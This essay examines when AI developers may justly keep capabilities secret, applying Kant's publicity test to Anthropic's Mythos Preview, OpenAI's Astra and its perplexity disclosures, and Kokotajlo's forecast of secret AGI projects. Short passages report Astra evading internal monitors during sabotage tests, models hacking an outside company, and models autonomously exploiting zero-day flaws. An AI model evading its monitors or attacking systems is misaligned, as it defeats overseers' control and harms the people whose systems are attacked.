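Knowing only that a model exists helps an attacker much less. Thieves already assume that leading developers have unreleased models. Claude Mythos Preview, which found the flaws Anthropic hashed, became public knowledge by accident on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that descriptions of it were in an unsecured data store. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers, and announced its defensive programme 12 days later. If the company had been hiding the model's existence for security, the leak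 doesn't seem to have harmed security much.

No one can break into a network by knowing how much AI speeds up a company's research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview published estimates of this speedup. Technical staff reported being about four times as productive with the model as with no AI. Anthropic estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

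However, Anthropic did not publish its best evidence for a related claim, that human researchers rather than AI had made the advances behind Mythos Preview's unusual jump in ability. It called the details "research-sensitive" and shared more of them with outside reviewers. So a developer that considered its model too dangerous to release could still publish the speed-up while withholding the methods.

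### Two models that their developers announced

A model's capability level is the most disputed of these secrets, because knowing what it can do might help both attackers and defenders. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that a model had dangerous hacking abilities while restricting who could use it.

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February. According to the system card, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced these capabilities and said it would not make the model generally available. Instead it gave access to a group of large companies and institutions, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

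The announcement was specific. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it, and OpenBSD's developers had already fixed it. According to the system card, outside testers found that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours, but failed in a simulation of the systems that run industrial equipment.

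OpenAI disclosed its model's abilities at an even earlier stage. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had come to this conclusion only the night before, and said it was announcing it to be transparent with the public and security experts.

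OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was rated Critical, the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. A model is Critical if it can develop working attacks of every severity, based on unknown flaws, against many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

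OpenAI said that Astra had taken over a computer through a well-defended browser but didn't name the browser. It reported two new flaws from another test to the software's maintainers. At first only a small group of testers would have access to the model's advanced cyber abilities, and people doing defensive work would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company wouldn't say when it would release the broadly available version. That version came out two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated the Critical rating in its opening lines.

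These cases show that a developer can disclose a model's capability level without giving everyone the capability. So the danger of releasing a model is not enough to justify a company's hiding its abilities.

The two accounts don't show that the disclosures were harmless. Both come from the developers, and an attacker encouraged by the disclosures would be unlikely to have told anyone. The accounts also don't show that the companies restricted access fairly. A hospital outside the programme learns that it is in danger but can't use the model to look for flaws in its own systems.

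### Was the announcement marketing?

Some people thought Anthropic had announced the danger mainly to impress them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called it "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's claims uncritically. But he accepted that the model was better at attacking software than earlier ones, and thought the people panicking were right about the problem, though not necessarily about its timing. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Schneier notes that OpenAI had promptly announced that it too had a model it wouldn't release to the general public.

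The most concrete evidence for the sceptics came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI security tools. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported that small, cheap models anyone can download had recovered much of the analysis Anthropic showcased. All eight models he tried found one of the featured bugs, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. However, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay that weighs the sceptics' arguments, points out that these models had a great deal of help, including directions to the relevant code and hints about what was wrong, which made the task much easier.

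In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi contrasts Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI was being cautious in general, because it didn't know what people might do with GPT-2. Anthropic had a specific danger in mind, and the flaws its model found in OpenBSD and elsewhere were real enough for the software's developers to fix.

If Anthropic's purpose had been to make an ordinary model seem frightening, its maxim would fail the publicity test, because people who knew the warning was a sales technique would not be impressed by it and would have good grounds for ignoring it. But an announcement can be good for business and still be sincere. We can separate the motives by asking whether Anthropic would have withheld the model with no publicity to gain. It probably would have, given what the model could do to browsers and operating systems.

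Cost is a second possible motive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos with dramatically higher scores*, leaked drafts described the model as very expensive to run and said that Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. Cost might therefore have delayed the release even if the model had been harmless. The security reason could still be true, but if cost alone would have been enough to delay the release, an honest statement of the policy would have to include it.

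The complaint that Anthropic disclosed too selectively seems stronger to me than the charge of marketing. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie (2026) say that the public saw a highlight reel. Contractors agreed with the model's severity rating for 89% of a sample of 198 reports, but Anthropic didn't say how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its results. A model that reports a thousand flaws, nine hundred of them imaginary, is much less useful to an attacker than one that is nearly always right. I find it hard to see how security could require a developer to hide the false-alarm rate, since publishing a high one would probably discourage attackers.

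### Whether the news itself is dangerous

A developer might reply that knowing about a capability can't be separated so neatly from having it, because learning that something can be done is often a large part of learning to do it. Researchers who know that a rival has succeeded no longer have to wonder whether the goal is possible, just as governments knew after 1945 that an atomic bomb would work.

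Criminals could benefit in the same way. Schneier reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 usable attacks on Firefox, compared with two from Anthropic's previous best model. A gang that had tried to attack browsers with AI and given up would then have a reason to try again with whatever models it could get. AISLE's experiment, which sceptics cited as evidence that Mythos wasn't special, also supports this worry, because it shows how much weaker models can do once someone points them at the right code.

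Attackers may also be able to act on the news faster than defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the organisations using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had come to take longer than finding them. A gang can start looking for flaws the day it hears the news, while a hospital may need months to replace an old booking system.

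Computer security experts have long heard arguments for secrecy, and experience has made them suspicious. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy, and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more briefly: "The enemy knows the system being used." This requirement is somewhat like Kant's test, since under both, a plan must still work when the people it is directed against know about it, but Kerckhoffs was judging whether a system was safe rather than whether it was just.

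People in the field call the opposite approach "security by obscurity". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* acknowledges that, of two equally well-built systems, the one with a secret design may be harder to attack. But people who rely on secrecy believe they are safer than they are, and they lose the help of outsiders who would have spotted their mistakes. The paper also points out that a flaw makes a system vulnerable whether or not anyone has described an attack.

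This tradition allows developers to keep weights and passwords secret, and to wait until a flaw is repaired before disclosing it. Capabilities also differ from ordinary flaws. If a model can break into networks, its developer can't report this to one maker who will then fix it, because everyone with a network needs to respond. Still, the tradition suggests asking what secrecy protects once someone else acquires the same ability.

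Suppose a careless company will release a comparable model in nine months, and a hospital needs six months to replace its weakest software.

| What the first developer does | When the careless company's model appears | How long the hospital is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, so the hospital starts work only when the model appears | Month 9 | Six months |
| Announces the capability at once | Month 9 | Not at all |
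| Announces the capability at once, which spurs the careless company on | Month 4 | Two months |
| Warns the hospital privately at once | Month 9 | Not at all |

Even when the announcement more than halves the time the careless company needs, the hospital is better off with the warning. Silence would be better if nobody else was going to develop the capability, or if the hospital would have ignored the warning. Neither can be ruled out in general, but Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The argument from dangerous news is therefore a fairly weak reason to stay silent about hacking abilities in 2026.

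A private warning works best because it gives the hospital time without encouraging anyone else. But the developer has to know whom to warn. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need advanced cyber abilities to protect themselves, and a secret shared with that many people is unlikely to stay secret. Schneier also worries that a few dozen partners will miss some software, such as that used in medical devices and regional banks. Specialists in those fields can help only if they know there is a problem.

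### How long a delay can last

The argument from dangerous news therefore supports a delay better than it supports silence. A developer could state its policy like this: "When we find that an unreleased model has a dangerous ability, we immediately warn the people best placed to reduce the danger. We tell everyone else once the most urgent repairs are done, or after 60 days at the latest." (The number of days is only an illustration.)

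This policy could survive publicity. Attackers would learn that the developer might be hiding something, but not what. Hospitals would learn that they might have to wait up to 60 days for a warning, and some of them would object. Their objection would be reasonable if the developer spent those days preparing its marketing, but much weaker if it spent them getting the hospitals' software vendors to repair their products, because the wait would then make the hospitals safer.

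A delay in disclosing a capability passes the publicity test if the developer uses it to protect the people it isn't telling, and if the delay ends on a date the developer can't keep postponing. The developer should also be able to explain why telling those people sooner would put them in more danger.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview does fairly well by this standard. Six weeks passed between the start of internal use and the announcement, and by then many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks. But nobody outside the company could have predicted this from its published rules. The model's system card says the Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require Anthropic to withhold it.

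Those rules also left the timing of disclosure rather open. A blog post called *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* examines a clause that gave Anthropic 30 days to publish its analysis of certain risky internal models. The 30 days began when Anthropic determined that a model was one of these, but the policy set no deadline for that determination, so Anthropic could delay publication by delaying the determination. According to the post, it is unclear whether Anthropic broke this rule, but it probably broke another, which required it to publish such an analysis when it publicly deployed a much more capable model. The policy didn't define "publicly deploy", so Anthropic could argue that giving the model to its first partners didn't count.

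OpenAI took one day to announce that Astra might be Critical, and another 25 to confirm it. Other developers could also disclose a tentative rating instead of staying silent until they have finished testing.

Waiting for a repair before disclosing a danger makes less sense when no repair is possible. If a model can explain a new route to a biological weapon, developers can't patch the human body as they would patch software. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that such news must reach biosecurity experts and government officials immediately. It also quotes Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants companies to tell the public sooner after they notice a capability, to give people more time to prepare.

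Here the developer has an excellent reason to hide the route for as long as it remains dangerous. It has a weaker reason to hide that its model has crossed the threshold, because officials may need public support for expensive precautions such as stockpiling vaccines. If the developer promised to disclose the crossing only "when the danger has passed", it might never have to disclose it.

### How a security reason becomes a pretext

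A developer can use a security reason to justify more and more secrecy without anyone deciding to deceive the public. Suppose that in the first year it withholds the exact steps of each attack its model finds. In the second, it also withholds the model's test scores, because attackers might use them to choose targets. In the third, it withholds the model's existence, because thieves might try to steal it. Each step seems like a small extension of the last. By the end, officials and hospitals don't know the model exists, and the company can still say that it withholds what would help attackers.

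A developer can judge whether security justifies keeping a secret by asking what the secret would let an attacker do that he couldn't do otherwise. An attacker with the weights could run the model, and one who knew of an unrepaired flaw could use it to break into a computer. Knowing that a model speeds up research by some percentage probably wouldn't help an attacker carry out an attack.

We can also look at whom the developer keeps the secret from. Mythos Preview's partners included many companies with thousands of employees, and Anthropic discussed the model's offensive abilities with American officials. If a developer shares a secret with its commercial partners but not with a regulator who could keep it equally safe, fear of attackers doesn't explain the difference. The developer could answer that regulators leak, as a few surely do, but it would have to explain why its partners leak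 less.

Disclosing a weakness is some evidence that a developer isn't using security as an excuse. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. It also said that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit certain kinds of sabotage. Both facts might encourage an attacker, but he can't learn from them which tricks work, and people relying on the safeguards need to know that they can fail.

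A company can hide a pretext more easily when it gives its reasons together. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview says the company removed some text because it might increase misuse, or because it was commercially sensitive and publishing it wouldn't benefit the public enough to justify the exposure. Anthropic said that everyone who reviewed the full text, including some people outside the company, would be asked whether the removals were appropriate. Some notes in the document also attribute a particular omission to protecting intellectual property. These notes are better than citing "security" for everything, because readers can see that those passages weren't removed to stop an attack and can judge the commercial reason separately.

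## Judging secrecy kept for competition

Anthropic made some of its cuts to the Mythos Preview risk report to keep information from rivals rather than attackers. Companies have always kept secrets from their rivals, and most people see nothing wrong with it. But a developer that stays silent "for competitive reasons" could be acting on either of two very different policies:

- "We keep our training methods to ourselves so that we can earn a return on them. Rivals and other researchers can't copy the methods or build on them until they work them out for themselves."
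- "We hide our lead from everyone so that no one can contest it until it is too late."

### Earning a return and hiding a lead

A developer can announce that it keeps its methods secret without defeating the purpose of the secrecy, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Rivals might still try to hire away the developer's researchers, and if they hired so many that the developer never earned a return on its methods, the policy would have failed. Under Luban's condition, that failure would not be a sign of injustice, because wanting a method without paying to develop it isn't a moral ground for frustrating the policy.

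Scientists who want to check the methods have a better complaint, though not a right to see them, and they may not have to wait forever. An inventor who patents and publishes her invention gets the sole right to use it, usually for 20 years. A company that chooses secrecy has no such protection from people who discover the method independently, so its secret often ends even if the company never sets a date.

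Publicity would defeat a policy of hiding a lead, as it would for Heron's developer. Whether this counts against the policy depends on who would contest the lead and why. Suppose a phone maker hides its new phone so that rivals can't copy it in time for Christmas. If rivals found out and rushed out a copy, they would do it to sell more phones, so we couldn't infer from the phone maker's failure whether its secrecy was just. Even if the phone maker keeps its secret, rivals can release a better phone next year, and officials can still order a recall if the batteries catch fire.

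The AI developer wants a lead that nobody can contest in these ways. Officials will be unable to restrict its models by the time they learn what the models can do. As in Heron's case, officials are justified in acting sooner to protect the public. A rival may also be justified in acting if the lead would shut her out for good, because she would be defending her freedom to compete. That would justify working faster or going to a regulator, but not stealing the weights.

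If the developer objects that no lead in AI is ever final, it can remove "until it is too late" from its policy and set a disclosure date that leaves others time to respond.

### Cases between the two

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that is unusually good at designing medicines, and says nothing for six months while it builds a product. If the model can't do anything dangerous, this is like hiding a new phone until its launch. But a model that designs medicines may also be able to design poisons, and then health officials need to know. The developer can tell them in confidence and still keep the model secret from its rivals until launch. If it doesn't tell the officials either, competition doesn't fully explain its silence.

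The developer might answer that officials won't keep the secret. The Trade Secrets Act of 1948 seems to make it a crime for American federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information. However, the legal scholar Christopher Morten argues that federal agencies have much more power to publish such secrets than people commonly believe. Written Description's *Christopher Morten* (2022) calls his argument provocative but ultimately compelling. If he is right, confiding in an agency carries some commercial risk. But a developer that stays silent because an agency might decide the public needs to know is hiding the capability from the public as well as from rivals.

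Anthropic's treatment of an outside investigation is a harder case. The company gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to sensitive data, including test scores for unreleased models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz of the blog thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate is uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

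Anthropic redacted much of the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company withheld details of what was driving the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Both reasons can survive publicity, since McCandlish published them himself and the details stayed secret. The public also learned about the speed-up itself, and its causes are close to being methods, so the secrecy looks much more like guarding methods than hiding a lead.

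The redacted analysis of bottlenecks, the things that might stop research from accelerating further, is the doubtful part. A rival could use it to decide where to spend money, but an official could also use it to work out how long she has to prepare. METR was able to say publicly that it had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, so the official has its conclusion but not all the evidence. The redactions also include some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risks.

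The report also shows how a company could hide a lead without publishing anything false. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, but had otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make this very hard to believe. A developer that published accurate scores for every product it sold but none for its internal models could give the public the wrong idea of how fast AI was improving.

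Lying to protect a trade secret is easier to judge. Cox (2022) argues in *Legitimizing Lies* that trade secret law sometimes accepts lies as a legitimate way to meet legal requirements, and may even require them. This might excuse a developer in court, but it doesn't under Kant's principle. Suppose its policy is to deny having a powerful model whenever admitting it would help rivals. Once people know this, they stop believing the denials. Rivals may have no right to the truth, but a hospital that decided not to repair its network because it relied on a denial would have strong grounds to object.

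### What OpenAI's perplexity scores measure

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, reported prediction scores as log-perplexities. The scores gave rivals information about the company's lead without revealing its methods.

A model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that could come next. We score each prediction by taking the natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next and removing the minus sign. The score is 0 if that probability was 100%, about 0.69 if it was 50%, and about 2.3 if it was 10%. Log-perplexity is the average score over all the tokens, so lower is better.

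The table gives the scores that Pachocki and Free Press Journal report. The middle column converts each score into a typical probability for the right token, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in written steps |
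| An upgraded later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Answer long-open questions in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The seemingly modest improvement from 37% to 47% took OpenAI from a chatbot to a system whose mathematical results arrived one after another in a single thread on the company's messaging system. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have been sure beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. So the scores help outsiders see how quickly OpenAI is progressing, but not what harm its next model could do to a hospital.

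Pachocki acknowledges that the scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but writes that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. OpenAI decided to publish despite a real commercial reason for secrecy, so other developers can't assume that such a reason settles the matter for them.

They could answer that disclosure did OpenAI little harm because its scores were flattering. Publishing scores may attract customers and investors to a company that is ahead but drive them away from one that is behind. Thezvi thinks publishing did hurt OpenAI, but it could hurt a struggling rival much more. Even so, that rival has no lead to hide, and its figures probably matter less to public safety.

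### Limits based on perplexity

Pachocki published the scores partly to propose that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For example, they might need something better than today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out. Developers would have to meet specified requirements before passing the first limit, and later limits would follow. He named no figure for the first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

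The reason to hurry is that AI may soon speed up the research behind pretraining. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances could come as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with those advances.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for such limits, and Pachocki admits several of them, as Mint's *Explained* describes. Developers train and test their models on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Outsiders can't inspect the company code that OpenAI used. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) and their colleagues built a benchmark covering 546 kinds of English text and code because a model that predicts one kind well may not predict another as well.

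Models can also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.90 on average, for a total of 90. Another predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 80 longer tokens. Its total is also 90, so its average is 1.125, which looks much worse. Developers could avoid this by dividing the total by the number of characters, but they would still need to test the models on the same text.

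More seriously, the scores cover only pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step can make it far more capable without lowering its score. On OpenAI's chart, thezvi finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit based only on perplexity would therefore have missed most of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

Even a perfect model could not predict all text, so the lowest possible score is above zero, and nobody knows its value either. A fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the avoidable error if this floor is 0.60, but only a sixth if it is 0.40. The same gap between two limits could therefore represent very different advances.

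Thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Thezvi doubts this but points out that OpenAI admits it tested on a fairly small amount of data.

An agreement could instead limit what models are able to do, if developers could predict those abilities before training. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula could predict performance on several popular tests from the training budget when the ratio of training text to model size was fixed. This is encouraging, but the formula can't predict abilities nobody has thought to test.

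Despite these problems, perplexity could be a useful warning sign if developers used it with other measures. A sudden fall in a company's score would be a good reason to ask questions, even if nobody could say exactly how much more capable its model had become.

### Claude's share of the research

Anthropic had disclosed a different sign of progress in September 2026, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company wanted to give the public, outside evaluators and governments a better view of what was happening.

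Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. This is level 4 on Anthropic's scale, which runs from 0, where AI does none of the work, to 5, where it works without any human involvement. Claude hadn't reached level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured, but more than 90% of the work was at level 3, where AI collaborates with people, or above.

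To get these figures, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI did the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

Anthropic measured itself, using its own product as the judge. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that the field has no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. A slightly generous grader could turn 20% into 26%, but it probably couldn't make almost no change look like a rise from under 1% to 26% unless it judged the earlier work by a different standard.

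Even if the 26% figure were accurate, it wouldn't measure how much faster the research was going. The quarter of tasks that Claude leads might be ones that were already quick, with people still doing the slow ones. METR's estimate that progress had doubled is more useful for judging speed, but it is much less certain than the automation figure seems when given as a single percentage.

The figure is still valuable as an example of disclosure. A rival can't reproduce Anthropic's methods by learning that Claude leads 26% of the work. A developer that refuses to say anything about AI's contribution to its research therefore needs a better reason than protecting its methods. The outside evaluators Anthropic has pledged to let in are also meant to monitor these measurements, so readers would rely less on the company's word for the next figure.

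### Agreements that need publicity

Pachocki's proposed limits would work only if developers could see each other's progress. Suppose two developers would both prefer to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 until monitoring improves, but each is afraid that the other would secretly continue. The table uses invented scores to show how good each outcome would be for one of them.

| | The other developer stops | The other developer secretly goes on |
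|---|---|---|
| This developer stops | 10 | −20 |
| This developer goes on | 8 | 0 |

If this developer is sure that the other will stop, it does best by stopping too. But suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is cheating. Stopping is now worth 4 on average (80% of 10, minus 20% of 20), while going on is worth 6.4 (80% of 8). It will go on, and if the other developer reasons the same way, both will break an agreement that both wanted to keep. With these scores, a developer does better by going on whenever it thinks the chance of cheating is above about 9%.

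Reliable public scores could reduce that suspicion. They would also expose a developer that signed the agreement while planning to cross the limit in secret, much like Kant's ruler who breaks his treaty promises.

Kant ends his appendix with an affirmative principle that seems to fit such agreements well: maxims that need publicity to achieve their purpose agree with both right and politics. He reasons that a policy that can succeed only in the open must suit the public's shared purpose, which he takes to be happiness. It must also overcome people's distrust, which it can do only by respecting their rights. The developers' agreement needs publicity to succeed, unlike the policy of hiding a lead, which depends on secrecy.

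Kant put off further discussion of this principle, and as it stands it seems false. A gangster who burns down the shops of people who won't pay him needs every shopkeeper to know that he does this. His policy depends on publicity, but it doesn't respect the shopkeepers' rights.

We could limit the principle to policies that need publicity to win people's trust, which is close to Kant's own remark about distrust. This would exclude the gangster, who only needs people to be afraid, but price fixing could still pass. Suppose the petrol stations in a town agree to keep their prices high, and each displays its price on a large sign so that the others can trust it not to undercut them. The signs create trust only among the owners, and drivers pay more for petrol.

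The leading AI developers might also use an agreement on a shared limit as an excuse to stop improving their products and raise their prices. To rule this out, the agreement has to depend on the trust of everyone whose rights it affects, including customers and people who might start a competing company. These people would need to know how the developers chose the limit and what would allow them to exceed it.

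The agreement may also not need publicity in Kant's sense. An inspector could visit each company and privately assure the others that it was keeping to the limit. The developers would then have the information they needed, even if the public never heard about the agreement. In that case, Kant's affirmative principle would not support the agreement, although it might still be a good one.

So the principle can't prove that an agreement to slow down is just, but it does suggest designing one to depend on checks by people outside the companies. If a company breaks a secret limit, only the other companies can object, and they may prefer to break it too.

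### Whether disclosure speeds up a race

A developer could hide its lead for a more generous reason than wanting nobody to contest it. It could claim to be protecting the public from a race, because rivals who learned of the lead would try harder to catch up and take less care.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) how he came to reject this argument. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He used to think that openness would cause an intense race, and that the winner might be someone who neglected safety or used AGI to seize power.

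He changed his mind mainly because he came to think the race was happening anyway. If rivals are already going nearly as fast as they can, announcing a milestone won't make them go much faster. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about an American project even if the American public doesn't. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In that case, secrecy mostly hid the project from people who might have supervised it.

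Kokotajlo also realised that he had been treating openness as all or nothing. He now suggests that the public should know what the latest systems can do without terrorists getting the weights. One of his proposals is a public leaderboard showing a company's best internal scores once its models pass an agreed level. He had hoped that good people would build AGI first, but now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse that much power. He thinks these questions are urgent because he forecasts that companies will try to keep AGI secret.

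He says he isn't confident about all this, and his claim that companies in the race always go as fast as they can is open to doubt. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had paused some training after its models hacked an outside company. The heads of several companies were also calling for slower development that September. A company that is holding back can still speed up, and it might do so if it learns that a rival is ahead.

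But secrecy can also frighten rivals. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead of them in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had very few, and the United States, which was actually ahead, spent a great deal of money trying to catch up. An AI company that can't see its rival's progress may likewise assume that the rival is far ahead.

What a developer discloses also matters. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap is a good reason to withhold the causes of a speed-up, because a rival who knows them can copy them. A rival who learns only that the pace of progress has doubled may want to go faster but still has to find out how. Disclosing general measures of progress therefore seems much less likely to intensify a race than disclosing methods, though nobody has shown that it has no effect.

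The publicity principle raises a further difficulty for a developer that hides its lead to keep rivals calm. If rivals knew about this policy, the developer's silence would no longer reassure them, because they would know it would stay silent even if it were far ahead. Some would speed up just to win, but others might reasonably fear that the developer was building something dangerous where nobody could check it. The developer could address that fear by letting an outside evaluator measure its progress and publish the result, but then it would no longer be hiding its lead.

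## Judging secrecy kept to avoid alarm or intervention

A developer that hides its lead to avoid alarming rivals may also want to avoid alarming the public and the government. It may expect that revealing what its unreleased model can do would lead to protests, a new law, or an order to stop. These motives are harder to defend than guarding against theft or earning a return on an invention, because the people the developer hides this information from are often the ones its model puts at risk.

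### A forecast of longer secrets

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that companies will act on these motives when they build AGI. He guessed in 2025 that a frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard about it, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this delay. Only a few teams, the company's leadership and its security staff would know what the latest systems could do, and a few dozen people would have to work out whether those systems were safe. Meanwhile, the company would use them to automate its research and build more powerful ones.

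A few months of secrecy matter more if research speeds up during them. If a model triples the speed of research, as the hypothetical Heron does, a company that hides it for six months makes as much progress before outsiders find out as it would otherwise have made in eighteen months.

Kokotajlo thinks the leaders will fear a public backlash, the chaos that publicity might bring, and competitors racing harder. "Privately", he adds, they may also fear that someone will shut them down or slow them. It makes sense that they would keep this last fear private, because announcing that they were hiding a model to stop officials from shutting them down would encourage officials to try.

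All of this is a forecast, and Kokotajlo offers the three-to-nine-month gap as a guess, without data. The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic took six weeks to announce Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, and OpenAI announced its worry about Astra within a day. But we know about these cases because the companies disclosed them, so we can't infer much from them about how long companies keep secrets they would rather not disclose. In November 2026, Mills reported a debate over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which is closer to what Kokotajlo predicted. Kokotajlo also accepts that he'll be wrong if companies can only train AGI in ways that are hard to conceal, such as by having it learn from millions of conversations with customers.

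He expects companies to tell the White House because a president who knew nothing about the project might believe a whistleblower and shut it down, while a president who already knew would think the whistleblower was a traitor. Telling one part of the government could therefore help a company hide the project more safely from everyone else.

### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He thinks its leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared that Congress would cut off its funding. Historical records support much, but not all, of his comparison.

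Most members of Congress didn't know they were funding the Manhattan Project. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson explains that officials at first took money from other military budgets. In 1944 they asked for $800 million, and congressional leaders hid it under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for. One senator was invited to the secret briefing by phone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* reports that the leaders told other members the money was for the war effort and beyond questioning.

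By 1945 the secret was becoming harder to keep. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that about 120,000 people worked on the project and that members of Congress were hearing rumours of great waste. He and his colleagues had told a House subcommittee in a closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion, but had declined to answer several other questions. Albert Engel, a congressman who often investigated military waste, was threatening to demand an investigation unless he learned more.

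Kokotajlo's claim about the motive is less certain. Patterson said that getting money from Congress while keeping the project secret was a constant problem, but he didn't mention any fear that Congress would cancel the project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that an official history gave the reasons for secrecy as patriotism, loyalty to the troops, keeping information from the enemy and preserving surprise. Officials might not have put a fear of Congress in writing, so Kokotajlo may still be right. If they did fear losing the money, they may have been too pessimistic. Engel and some colleagues eventually visited the project's site in Tennessee, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote that they were so impressed that they asked if it needed more money. Edmondson warns that some of what Groves said should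 be treated with skepticism.

Kokotajlo is right that the project failed to hide from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on the bomb, was passing its secrets to Moscow. As Aftergood (2014) points out in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, officials were mistaken in 1944 when they believed they had stopped spies from getting any substantial information.

Under the publicity principle, hiding the bomb from Germany and hiding it from Engel would be separate policies. If Germany had frustrated the first, Luban's condition would require us to disregard the failure, because the Nazis had no justifiable grounds for frustrating it. But Engel rightly said that, as a member of the Appropriations Committee, he had a duty to find out what the War Department was spending public money on. Officials could reasonably worry that he would talk, but they couldn't reasonably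 want him to have no way of doing his job.

To get round this, Patterson recommended showing Engel roughly how much had been spent on land, roads and housing, and letting two senators and two congressmen of outstanding discretion visit the main sites. Similarly, an AI developer could let an official find out whether an unreleased model is dangerous without giving her the weights.

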